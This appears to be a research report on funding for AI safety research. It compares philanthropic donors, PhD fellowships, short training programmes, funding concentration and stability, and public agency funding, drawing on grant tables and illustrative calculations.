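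Weaver's support for molecular biology at the Rockefeller Foundation suggests that concentrating funding is not necessarily a mistake. But the foundation chose a field and left many scientists to decide which problems to study within it. When the main donor in a field as small as AI safety concentrates on one approach, researchers with other ideas have few other sources of funding.

Open Philanthropy issued a call for technical proposals in 2025, which let researchers propose their own ideas. Calls, including NSF's, also steer research, because applicants write about what they think the funder wants. Coefficient Giving now goes further. Its staff consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think should exist, and it has started a programme, Project Tailwind, to find founders for them. It also encourages existing grantees to propose larger plans.

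SFF's tables give more direct evidence that the choice of judges affects which topics get funded. In 2024 the Fairness advisers recommended $326,000 for an AI governance laboratory at Brown University and $365,000 for Emma Pierson's research at Berkeley. Advisers on the other tracks could have supported both projects but recommended nothing for either. Some may have left them to colleagues who were more enthusiastic. Still, the recommendations came from people SFF had recruited specifically to consider fairness, and without them both projects might have received nothing.

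Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety's "epistemic culture", the habits and values by which a community produces knowledge. They analysed the community's online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and the study of existential risk brought overlapping groups into one community, whose efforts to recruit people and produce knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a university group, read the community's forums, follow its career advice and then do the research it considers important. Grants from donors who share the community's views, including the FTX Future Fund, helped it grow.

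The study describes this process in detail but doesn't measure how much the money changed it. It examines one community closely but doesn't cover neighbouring ones, such as the people who work on AI's present harms, in the same depth. Any scientific field has its own training, meetings and ideas about which questions matter, so the study would need a comparison to show that AI safety is unusually closed. The shared beliefs also came before most of the money, so donors and researchers may have agreed on the topics because they had read the same books.

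Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, argue that members of the donors' movement, effective altruism, try to direct research and to change who counts as an expert. They used documents and interviews to compare the movement's work on tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. For AI safety they drew on 46 interviews from an earlier project on the movement and related groups, plus 15 new ones. One interviewee asked how far "a smart but non-expert person" could get by reading. Others admitted that their numbers were less reliable than they had first seemed. The interviews show that people in the movement wanted to influence research and doubted their own expertise, but they don't show how much influence these people had.

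Peer review would not have been neutral either, since reviewers from neighbouring fields might have preferred work on robustness or formal verification, but they would at least have been outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people who do not share the field's assumptions, which a donor's chosen advisers may find hard to provide.

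### The case for speed, judgement and openness

Donors can reply that peer review also does harm by keeping some people's work from ever starting. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been working alone on interpretability for six months. The money paid for six more months, during which he released a software library that other researchers now use. He later became head of model transparency at Britain's AI safety institute. NSF takes proposals from institutions, so Bloom could hardly have applied there, and he might have taken another job before an agency finished reviewing his proposal.

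Speed is most valuable if powerful AI systems arrive soon, as Coefficient Giving expects they may. If they take decades, a six-month delay matters much less than choosing the right project. Fast decisions also suit small grants better than large ones, because a donor who wastes $25,000 can afford to try again. A mistaken $10 million grant wastes far more money and can draw talented people into an unpromising line of work for years.

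The S-process gives unorthodox applicants an advantage that most panels don't, because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic adviser. But connections may still matter. The adviser who warned about large requests was not an effective altruist, and he thought that reputations and relationships within the movement had strongly influenced his round. Most of the money went to organisations with explicit links to effective altruism. He found that advisers asked whether they knew and could trust an applicant, and that a vague doubt about competence could seriously damage an applicant's chances. He also thought that organisations applied too rarely, and that SFF had more money than good places to give it. An outsider with a credible plan had a real chance if at least one adviser took the time to understand it.

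## PhD fellowships and the training of researchers

Science agencies train researchers mainly by paying for doctorates, and some of those students become professors who train others. AI safety donors also funded doctorates on a small scale for several years. They have since spent far more on courses, events and short programmes that lead people into AI safety jobs.

### How agencies pay for doctorates

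In 2024, 58 percent of new doctorate holders in computer and information sciences had funded their studies mainly through traineeships or research assistantships. Research assistantships are usually paid from a supervisor's grant. Federal research grants pay for nearly half of all research assistantships, according to *Education, Training, and Academic R&D*, a report from the US government's science and engineering statistics office (NCSES). A field whose professors hold few grants can therefore train few students this way.

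Fellowships give students more freedom to choose their own subject. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship has supported more than 70,000 people since 1952. It pays students $37,000 a year for three years, which they can spread over five. Their university gets $16,000 for each of the three years in place of tuition and fees, bringing the total award to $159,000. Under NSF's current rules, fellows may move to another university after the first year, and they owe no work or repayment. Applicants must be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents who are about to start graduate study or have just started.

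Nearly 14,000 people applied for NSF PhD fellowships in 2026, and NSF announced 2,500 awards. A *Nature* report, republished in *Scientific American* as "NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move", counted 2,599, including 103 in AI or machine learning, but gave no separate figure for AI safety.

### Open Philanthropy's fellows

Open Philanthropy began funding doctorates in 2018, on more generous terms than NSF's. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) describes an offer of up to five years of support, with possible renewal. Each year, students would receive a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. Fellows studied in Britain, Canada and Switzerland as well as the United States.

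The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and its announcements for 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1.245 million |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2.325 million |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.3 million |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | $1.84 million |

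For 2021, Open Philanthropy's announcement gives totals of four fellows and $1 million but describes five fellows. The table uses the figures from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. By those figures, the 41 fellowships cost about $9 million, or $220,000 each. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellowships.

In the first four years, Open Philanthropy received more than 1,100 applications for 30 places. It accepted less than 3 percent of applications, compared with about 18 percent for NSF in 2026. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of research. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring them together once or twice a year to create a community.

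Some of the fellows would have done a doctorate anyway. The program welcomed applications from students who already had funding, and the 2020 class included a Rhodes Scholar at Oxford. Chris Maddison, a 2018 fellow, was already a research scientist at DeepMind. The fellowship may have changed what such students worked on or whom they knew, but it did not bring them into AI research.

The early fellows also worked on a wide range of subjects. Noam Brown, in the first class, had built a program that beat leading poker players. Aidan Gomez, in the second, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. None of the seven biographies from 2018 mentions aligning AI with human values or intentions, though some describe work on reliability and safety. At least six of the eleven from 2022 mention alignment. Open Philanthropy may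 have become more selective about topics, or more students may have wanted to work on alignment by then.

The 2022 class of PhD fellows was the last in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, and the organisation does not seem to have explained why it stopped funding them. In November 2022 it gave $2.05 million to MATS, a programme that trains researchers in months. That was more than it had committed to the 2022 class seven months earlier.

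### The Buterin fellowship and its conditions

The Future of Life Institute started a similar fellowship in 2021 and named it after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees and provides a $10,000 fund for research costs, with an annual stipend of $40,000 at American, British and Canadian universities. Oregon State University's notice to students, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, gives the stipend as "up to $40,000". The institute also reimburses shortlisted applicants for the cost of applying to up to five doctoral programmes.

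This fellowship has a narrower subject than Open Philanthropy's. Students must work on reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. Work on preventing collisions between self-driving cars counts only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing that risk. Work on making AI systems more capable in general doesn't count.

By October 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 17 PhD fellows. Eight joined in 2022, and two or three have joined each year since. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four postdoctoral fellows, who receive $80,000 a year. According to *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the postdoctoral awards last three years, subject to a satisfactory report each year.

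Unlike NSF, the institute sets a condition concerning fellows' later careers. Fellows must acknowledge its view that joining a company that is "racing to build AGI/ASI" (artificial general intelligence or artificial superintelligence) without pushing for strong, binding regulation does humanity more harm than good, even if they join a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies.

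A fellow who takes a job at one of them within two years of finishing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay, including any bonuses and stock options, every month to a charity that the fellow and the institute agree on. Someone who earned $400,000 a year would have to give away $200,000 a year, as much as the stipend provides over five years. The published wording sets no end date for the donations.

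The institute says it wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, and a researcher with shares in an AI company has a reason to play down the risks of its products. But the pledge may also discourage students who want to work on safety at the companies that build AI systems. Fellows who stay in universities or join nonprofits give up nothing, so the pledge favours those careers, though it doesn't create any posts in them.

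### A pause with no end date

The Future of Life Institute is not accepting fellowship applications in autumn 2026. It says it wants to reassess the programme's direction, and it has not said when applications might reopen. The last deadline for PhD applicants was in November 2025, so a student who had planned to apply a year later must find other support or wait.

Lack of money is probably not the reason. Longterm Wiki, an automated database that contains errors, traces the fellowship to a $665.8 million gift from Buterin. At Open Philanthropy's average cost per fellowship, 17 would cost about $3.7 million, less than 1 percent of that sum. Even though the institute had a large endowment, students depended on it continuing to believe in the programme.

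Public fellowships have been unsteady too. NSF usually made about 2,000 awards a year but cut the number to 1,000 in April 2025 and added 500 more a few months later. It opened applications for 2026 more than two months late and stopped accepting second-year graduate students, then made a record number of awards. It expects to make about 1,500 in the next round.

Even in the worst of those years, though, applicants were competing for 1,000 places. In autumn 2026, neither of the two main private fellowships for AI safety was taking applications, but students who met NSF's citizenship rules could still propose a safety topic to it. The grant directory Granted AI lists a PhD fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation with a November 2025 deadline, but that fellowship covers only cooperation problems involving AI systems.

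### Where the fellows went

The two PhD programmes supported 53 different students between 2018 and 2026, counting only once the five people who appear on both funders' lists. NSF made almost twice that many awards in AI and machine learning in 2026 alone, though probably few of those students work on safety.

Neither funder's list records what most fellows did next. The Future of Life Institute gives a later post for only one of its 17, Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Open Philanthropy describes its fellows as they were when they won, but its 2020 announcement shows that Maddison was by then supervising one of the new fellows, Dami Choi, at Toronto. The lists identify two professors among the 53 fellows. The real number is probably higher, but the lists give no comparable count of those who joined companies or nonprofits.

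Companies were interested in Open Philanthropy's PhD fellows early. At least nine of the 41 had already worked or interned at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook or Amazon when they won the award.

The donors also disagree about what a good outcome would be. Asya Bergal, who announced Open Philanthropy's 2021 call and now works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, recently published eight people's accounts of how they came to do work she considers valuable. One of them joined OpenAI, and the Future of Life Institute would ask him to give away half his pay. The others went to research organisations, grantmakers or groups that recruit and train people, and none describes taking a university post.

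Bergal chose these people because she admired their work and wanted to encourage others to do capacity-building, so they are not a fair sample. Their accounts do show how attractive a job could be compared with a degree. Four of the eight interrupted their studies. Apollo Research's founder, for example, began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety, paused it, joined MATS in early 2023 and then started the company.

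### Training in months

Coefficient Giving uses "capacity-building" to mean most of what others call field-building. Bergal's team granted more than $150 million for it in 2025, almost 17 times the cost of all Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowships. MATS is one of the team's biggest grantees, but the money also pays for career advice, conferences and university groups, so only part of it funds training.

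At MATS, participants spend a few months on a research project, mentored by an experienced researcher. Stanford students started the programme while studying full-time. Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, joined the pilot after a doctorate in physics. During the research phase, he sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme and was invited to help run it.

Other programmes are similarly short. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* describes a grant of about $1 million in January 2024 for a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. The following year, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, the Alliance received about $2.3 million for two fellowship programmes and a conference. Even allowing for the conference, that is about as much as Open Philanthropy committed to any single class of PhD fellows.

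AI companies now offer this kind of training too. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) describes four-month fellowships that pay $3,850 a week. A fellow earns roughly $67,000 over the four months, nearly twice NSF's annual stipend. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 of computing power each month and expects publishable work by the end. A doctoral student with $10,000 for research costs cannot run experiments on that scale without help from a supervisor or a company.

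The best evidence on what these programmes achieve comes from a survey Bergal's team ran in 2023. The team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60 percent named at least one capacity-building programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only six people, or 2 percent, named MATS, which was still new, and seven named one of two bootcamps run by Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory.

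No PhD fellowship was among the survey's common answers, though 14 people named Open Philanthropy itself, and some may have meant a fellowship. The survey measures what drew people into the work, whereas a doctorate mainly teaches them how to do it. It also leaves out anyone who attended a programme and then chose another career. The team was evaluating its own grants, and people are often wrong about what they would have done otherwise.

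Short programmes also rely on earlier education. Kidd and Apollo's founder had each spent years in graduate school before MATS. A few months may be enough for a trained scientist or programmer to move to a new subject, but may not be enough to replace that training.

### The shortage of supervisors

A fellowship pays for a student's time, but the student still needs a supervisor. Open Philanthropy's fellows clustered where suitable supervisors already worked. Twelve of the 41 were at Berkeley and 11 at Stanford. Berkeley professor Moritz Hardt supervised or co-supervised four of them, and his colleague Jacob Steinhardt three.

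New professors would have a larger effect over time. If a professor has five students and each takes five years, one finishes every year on average. Ten such professors would produce 50 doctorates in the five years after their first students graduate, more than the fellowships Open Philanthropy awarded in five years. The students would still need funding, but a professor can apply for it from many sources.

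Short programmes partly avoid the shortage because a mentor commits a few months instead of five years and doesn't need a university post. Max Nadeau, one of the people in Bergal's collection, became a teaching assistant at a Redwood bootcamp with three weeks to learn the material. He later interned at Redwood and took a job in grantmaking. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* now lists him and several of his colleagues as a mentoring group.

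People can thus move from student to teacher very quickly, which helps a small field grow. But new researchers may learn mostly from people with similar views and little more experience than they have. In this case, the mentors also work for the field's largest donor. In 2018, Open Philanthropy described two scholarships, whose cost it put at about $159,000, as support for "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers".

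Donors built some teaching capacity in universities. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Berkeley helped Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Three of the 2022 fellows had worked or interned there before or during their doctorates, Russell was supervising a fourth, and the first Buterin postdoctoral fellow joined the centre. Agencies fund centres in the hope of results like these, but Berkeley already employed Russell before the grant.

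Critics say that donors built a quick route into research jobs and neglected professorships. This is a fair description of donors' spending on training, but it is harder to say how many professors the field lacks as a result. More than 1,100 people applied for 30 fellowships, which suggests that student funding was also scarce, unless most of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

### Was there time for a doctorate?

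Donors can reply that five years was too long to wait. If AI may transform the world within a few years, someone who can start useful research in four months is worth more than someone who will finish a thesis in 2031. Training a professor takes even longer. If a student needs five years for a doctorate and one to find a post, and their first supervised student needs another five, that second student finishes 11 years after the first one started.

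The table shows how much the argument depends on the forecast, assuming that the chance of transformative AI arriving is the same every year. The first row uses Karnofsky's 2016 minimum of a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and the other rows are only illustrations.

| Chance of arrival each year | Chance that a new doctoral student finishes first | Chance that this student's own first student finishes first |
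|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | 97% | 94% |
| 3% | 86% | 72% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% |
| 25% | 24% | 4% |

Karnofsky's minimum estimate of the chance of transformative AI gave donors little reason to avoid funding doctorates in 2016. If the chance were 10 percent each year, a student would still probably finish a doctorate before transformative AI arrived, but training a future professor would probably take too long. At 25 percent a year, even a doctorate would probably take too long. Donors who thought transformative AI was much more likely than Karnofsky's minimum could reasonably have preferred short programmes from the start.

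The calculation assigns no value to a student's work before graduation, so it understates the value of a doctorate. Three Buterin fellows from the class of 2022, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, helped write a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI systems with human feedback. They were doing research on current systems within about a year of joining the programme. Doctoral students can also take on problems that need more than four months of work.

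Donors could have added supervisors without waiting 11 years by paying universities to hire researchers who already had doctorates. Those professors' first students would have finished about five years later, so if donors had filled such posts in 2018, the first students could have graduated in 2023, when MATS and the bootcamps were still new.

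## How much was given, by how few, and how steadily

A university can promise a professor a career or a student five years of support only if it expects the money to last. Annual funding for AI safety grew from under $2 million in 2014 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, so the field as a whole has struggled more to keep up with growth than to survive cuts. But most of the money came from a few fortunes, and one of them disappeared within days in November 2022.

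### Annual totals

No source covers the whole period, so the table joins estimates that measure different things. For 2014 to 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counted what organisations spent on reducing existential risk from machine superintelligence. The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which covers research on risks from advanced AI but leaves out subjects such as fairness and privacy. From 2024, the table uses Coefficient Giving's totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building, which exclude other donors.

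The last column shows what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave to all causes, not only AI. Each total is the sum of the rounds listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* or, for 2025, in its recommendations.

| Year | AI safety funding | What the figure covers | SFF, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, including company teams | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same | – |
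| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same | – |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same, forecast | – |
| 2018 | No comparable figure | | – |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruists, as estimated by 80,000 Hours | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk, as estimated by the philosopher Toby Ord | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | No comparable figure | | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | About $32 million | FTX Future Fund only, February to August | $18.1 million |
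| 2023 | About $80 million | Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving only, commitments | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | Same | $34.3 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Same, expected | $20–40 million, expected |

Growth rates are reliable only between rows that measure the same thing. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023 and, by a count of its public grants on a similar definition, $63.6 million in 2024, an increase of 38 percent. Using the $168 million figure for 2024 instead would suggest that its giving more than tripled. That figure probably includes security and field-building grants that the count left out, as well as some grants that were not public.

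Annual totals also depend on when a source counts a grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money when researchers spent it, so it assumed that winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition spent none of their grants that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, $7 million in awards adds nothing to the 2015 total and about $2.6 million to the 2016 total. Coefficient Giving counts grants when it commits the money, so Redwood Research's two-year grant of more than $70 million counts entirely toward its 2026 total. Coefficient Giving's total could fall in 2027 without any grantee having less to spend.

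The early rows also include safety researchers at AI companies, at an assumed cost of $300,000 each, but the later rows do not. McAleese separately estimated the cost of safety teams at four companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture) at $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. He multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubled it to allow for other costs. Adding his estimate to the 2023 figure would raise that figure by 40 percent.

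McAleese left out of his chart a gift of about $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The gift was roughly twice what he found Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since its founding, and including it would have obscured the other funding. Leaving it out seems right for a measure of research funding, since the institute had not yet granted most of the money.

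### Counting each dollar once

AI safety funders often give to one another, so adding up their totals can count the same dollar twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, got about 40 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. McAleese subtracted those gifts from Open Philanthropy's total and counted them only in the smaller fund's. This corrects the sum but makes the field look less dependent on Open Philanthropy than it was.

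The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million in grants organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Jaan Tallinn also funded. Adding the two programmes' full totals would count that money twice. Some recipients had received their Lightspeed money in advance from SFF or a sister organisation. SFF listed those sums under Lightspeed when reporting who recommended them, and under the organisation that paid when reporting who distributed them.

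A new fund does not always mean a new donor. Lightcone Commons opened in 2026 with an expected $20 million, but its first funders include Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. A fund may also account for only part of its donor's giving. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports grants of $51 million for 2024, more than twice SFF's total that year.

These problems make shares less exact than they look. In 2023, Open Philanthropy provided about 57 percent of what the three funds in the table gave to AI safety. That figure is not adjusted for Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund.

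### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

AI safety received about a fifth of this. McAleese's figure of $32 million for February to August includes $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for alignment theory research at Cornell University. If AI safety had kept the same share of the Future Fund's planned budget, it would have received between $20 million and $200 million a year. The upper figure is more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave the field in 2023.

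The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their letter, they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). It isn't clear how much of the promised money had arrived. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the grants made at around $100 million, well below the $160 million the fund had reported awarding, but does not separate money promised from money paid.

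Some university researchers never received the money they expected. Others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. Prosecutors had accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, so the grant money might have belonged to those customers. Five months after FTX's collapse, The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described recipients who still feared they would have to pay the money back.

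According to McAleese, recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August 2022, three months before FTX's bankruptcy. An organisation could therefore have spent a grant on salaries and then owed the money to FTX's creditors. This is worse than losing a renewal, because a careful manager can plan for a grant to end but will not usually keep enough in reserve to repay one that has already been spent.

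Grantees that had other funding suffered less. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, was expecting payments in 2023 and 2024 from another Bankman-Fried charity, which put them on hold. Its leaders told staff they would continue the work with other resources, which a researcher living on a single Future Fund grant could not do.

### Who covered the gap

Tallinn was the most visible replacement funder. SFF's grants rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023. The increase of $24.2 million is about three quarters of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety, although some of the increase went to other causes. SFF's giving had already grown quickly before the collapse, so the timing alone does not show that Tallinn was trying to replace the lost grants.

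Five new grantmakers also started in 2023, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023), and four of them were together committing $8.5–9.7 million. Skoglund and Jona did not know how much of this was additional money and called their observations "hot takes". Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications and another newcomer, the Nonlinear Network, about 500. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers, who until recently had lacked good projects to fund, now lacked money.

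Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, had money but too few people to give it away. It planned to give $700 million to all causes in 2023, but only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund reported a shortfall of $450,000 a month for the next six months. The total, $2.7 million, was less than 0.4 percent of Open Philanthropy's planned giving. The shortfall arose partly because the two organisations had agreed to become more independent, and Open Philanthropy had switched to matching other donors' gifts.

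Tallinn's funding was also tied to the price of cryptocurrency. In 2020 he pledged that each year for five years he would give away at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, which committed him to $42 million. He gave more than that in 2024 and has continued to give since the pledge ended, but grantees no longer have a formula for predicting the amount.

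Other gifts rose and fell in the same way. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* links several 2017 donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to that year's rise in cryptocurrency prices. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, more than 12 times its total donations in 2014. For several years, a fall in the volatile cryptocurrency market could have hurt Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and many of MIRI's donors at once.

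SFF has since tried to make its grantees less dependent on it. In 2025, $9.7 million of its recommendations, or 28 percent, was in matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, $1,392,000 was a matching pledge. These pledges give other donors a reason to contribute, but they also pass some of the risk to the grantee, which gets less if nobody else gives.

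### The growth of 2026

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its individual grants have also grown larger. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That grant would have used almost all of Coefficient Giving's 2024 budget for this work.

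Coefficient Giving is spending so quickly partly because transformative AI may come soon, and partly because it wants organisations to be large enough to make good use of new money from other philanthropists. It expects that money but does not know how much will come or when.

The table below compares the main funders. The 2026 figures, except those for Coefficient Giving and SFF, are rough public estimates, and they do not all use the same definition of AI safety.

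| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $34 million | $20–40 million |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The 2026 estimate is simply twice Longview's growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of models, so only part of the $250 million will pay for AI safety research. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced systems and the welfare of AI systems. SFF's figures cover all causes, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that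 86 percent of that year's money went to AI.

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share of the five funders' total was 74 percent in 2025 and will be about 58 percent in 2026. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give only half as much as expected, the 2026 share will be 70 percent.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 2.5 for 2026. The field has more donors than before, but its funding is still concentrated among a few.

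Growth on this scale makes the largest donor harder to replace. Redwood's new grant is worth about $35 million a year. If Coefficient Giving did not renew it, SFF's whole 2025 budget would not quite cover the loss. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity on its three-year grant and will face a similar problem when the money ends. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned of a "funding cliff" in 2017, because grants to FHI and to the Future of Life Institute's winners were due to end in 2018, but those grants were small enough for one new donor to replace.

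Some organisations have reduced this risk by using several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI has five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by AI companies. FAR.AI argues that this variety will help it survive changes in funding. How much it helps depends on the size of each contribution, which the announcement does not give. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in its 2025 round, about 3 percent of the total, and most of that was a matching pledge.

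### Donors who own shares in AI companies

A safety researcher may find that a company's product is dangerous, or persuade a government to delay it. Either result could lower the company's share price, and a donor whose funding for the researcher comes from those shares would then lose money.

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a funder with a financial interest in AI, because so much of its wealth depends on one company, OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience programme. The foundation could be entirely sincere and still prefer research that makes OpenAI's products safer to sell over research that argues against selling them. It also has a strong financial reason to prevent a disaster, which would badly hurt the company. These interests give it reason to fund work on reliability, security and misuse, but much less reason to fund critics who think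 companies should stop building more powerful systems.

Employees and former employees of AI companies are another likely source. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) lists the gifts of one donor, who compiled it while deciding whether to take part in a round for donating OpenAI shares. Having many such donors would spread the decisions among more people and might support a wider range of views, but their money would still depend on how well the same few companies do.

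The conflict of interest dates back to at least 2021, when Tallinn led an investment round in Anthropic that Moskovitz also joined. Both had already funded safety research for years, so they did not start in order to protect that investment. The investment could still affect which criticisms of Anthropic they find persuasive, and their grantees may hesitate to criticize the company. Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares or letting people with no stake in the company choose the grants.

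One argument for funding AI safety with AI wealth is that shares in AI companies tend to rise when AI advances quickly, so donors who hold them have more to give just as the need for research is growing. But if a serious accident or a new law stopped a company from releasing its products, its shares would fall, and funding for independent researchers could shrink when governments most wanted their advice.

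### Is public money steadier?

Recent American budgets support the belief that governments are steadier funders, at least in their totals. Congress largely rejected the White House's proposed 37 percent cut in research funding. The White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half in fiscal 2026, but Congress cut it by only a few percent. Universities and scientific societies had months to argue against the cuts before legislators decided, a chance the Future Fund's grantees did not have.

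Individual researchers fared worse than the totals suggest. In 2025 NSF terminated more than a thousand grants, many because the government no longer wanted to support subjects such as diversity in science or misinformation. The number of new PhD fellowships fell by a quarter that year, rose 73 percent in 2026, and will fall 42 percent in the next round if NSF makes as few awards as it expects to. SFF's totals varied more, rising 134 percent in 2023, falling 43 percent in 2024 and rising 43 percent in 2025. The difference is still smaller than most people would expect between a national government and one Estonian investor.

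Philanthropic and public funding can end for different reasons. A donor can lose a fortune overnight, and creditors may then reclaim grants that the recipients have already spent. American science agencies cannot go bankrupt like this. A donor can also lose interest, and nobody can appeal to a legislature to restore the grants. A government hostile to a subject can end public support for it at several agencies at once, and the quality of the research may not protect it. Private donors can normally keep paying after a change of government.

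That makes the mix of funders more important than the steadiness of any one of them. Suppose a donor who could support the field alone has a 5 percent chance of stopping each year, or about a 40 percent chance over ten years. If there are two such funders and their troubles are unrelated, the chance that both stop within ten years is 16 percent. If both fortunes depend on the price of the same shares, that chance could be close to 40 percent. A second donor with AI shares would therefore protect researchers less than a public programme of the same size, even if the programme were just as likely to close.

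## Did public money follow private money?

Governments began opening programmes specifically for AI safety research in 2023, years after the main donors had started funding it. NSF announced a programme on safe learning systems, the British government founded an AI safety institute, and in 2026 NSF and DARPA announced a joint programme. Donors may have shown agencies that the field was worth funding, as they did with molecular biology. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have alarmed governments into funding the field at the same time, even if they had never heard of the donors.

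### How to tell the explanations apart

A rise in public spending after donors enter a field doesn't show that the donors caused the increase. Showing that requires an estimate of what public spending would have been without them, and the best available estimate usually comes from a similar field that the donors did not fund.

Suppose donors support research on deceptive AI systems but not on privacy, and annual public spending rises from $10 million to $30 million for deception and from $10 million to $25 million for privacy. Something other than the donors, such as the release of ChatGPT, probably caused the $15 million increase for privacy and would have caused a similar increase for deception. The remaining $5 million of the increase for deception is evidence of crowding in. If spending on privacy had instead risen to $40 million, deception would have received $10 million less than expected,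 which would suggest displacement.

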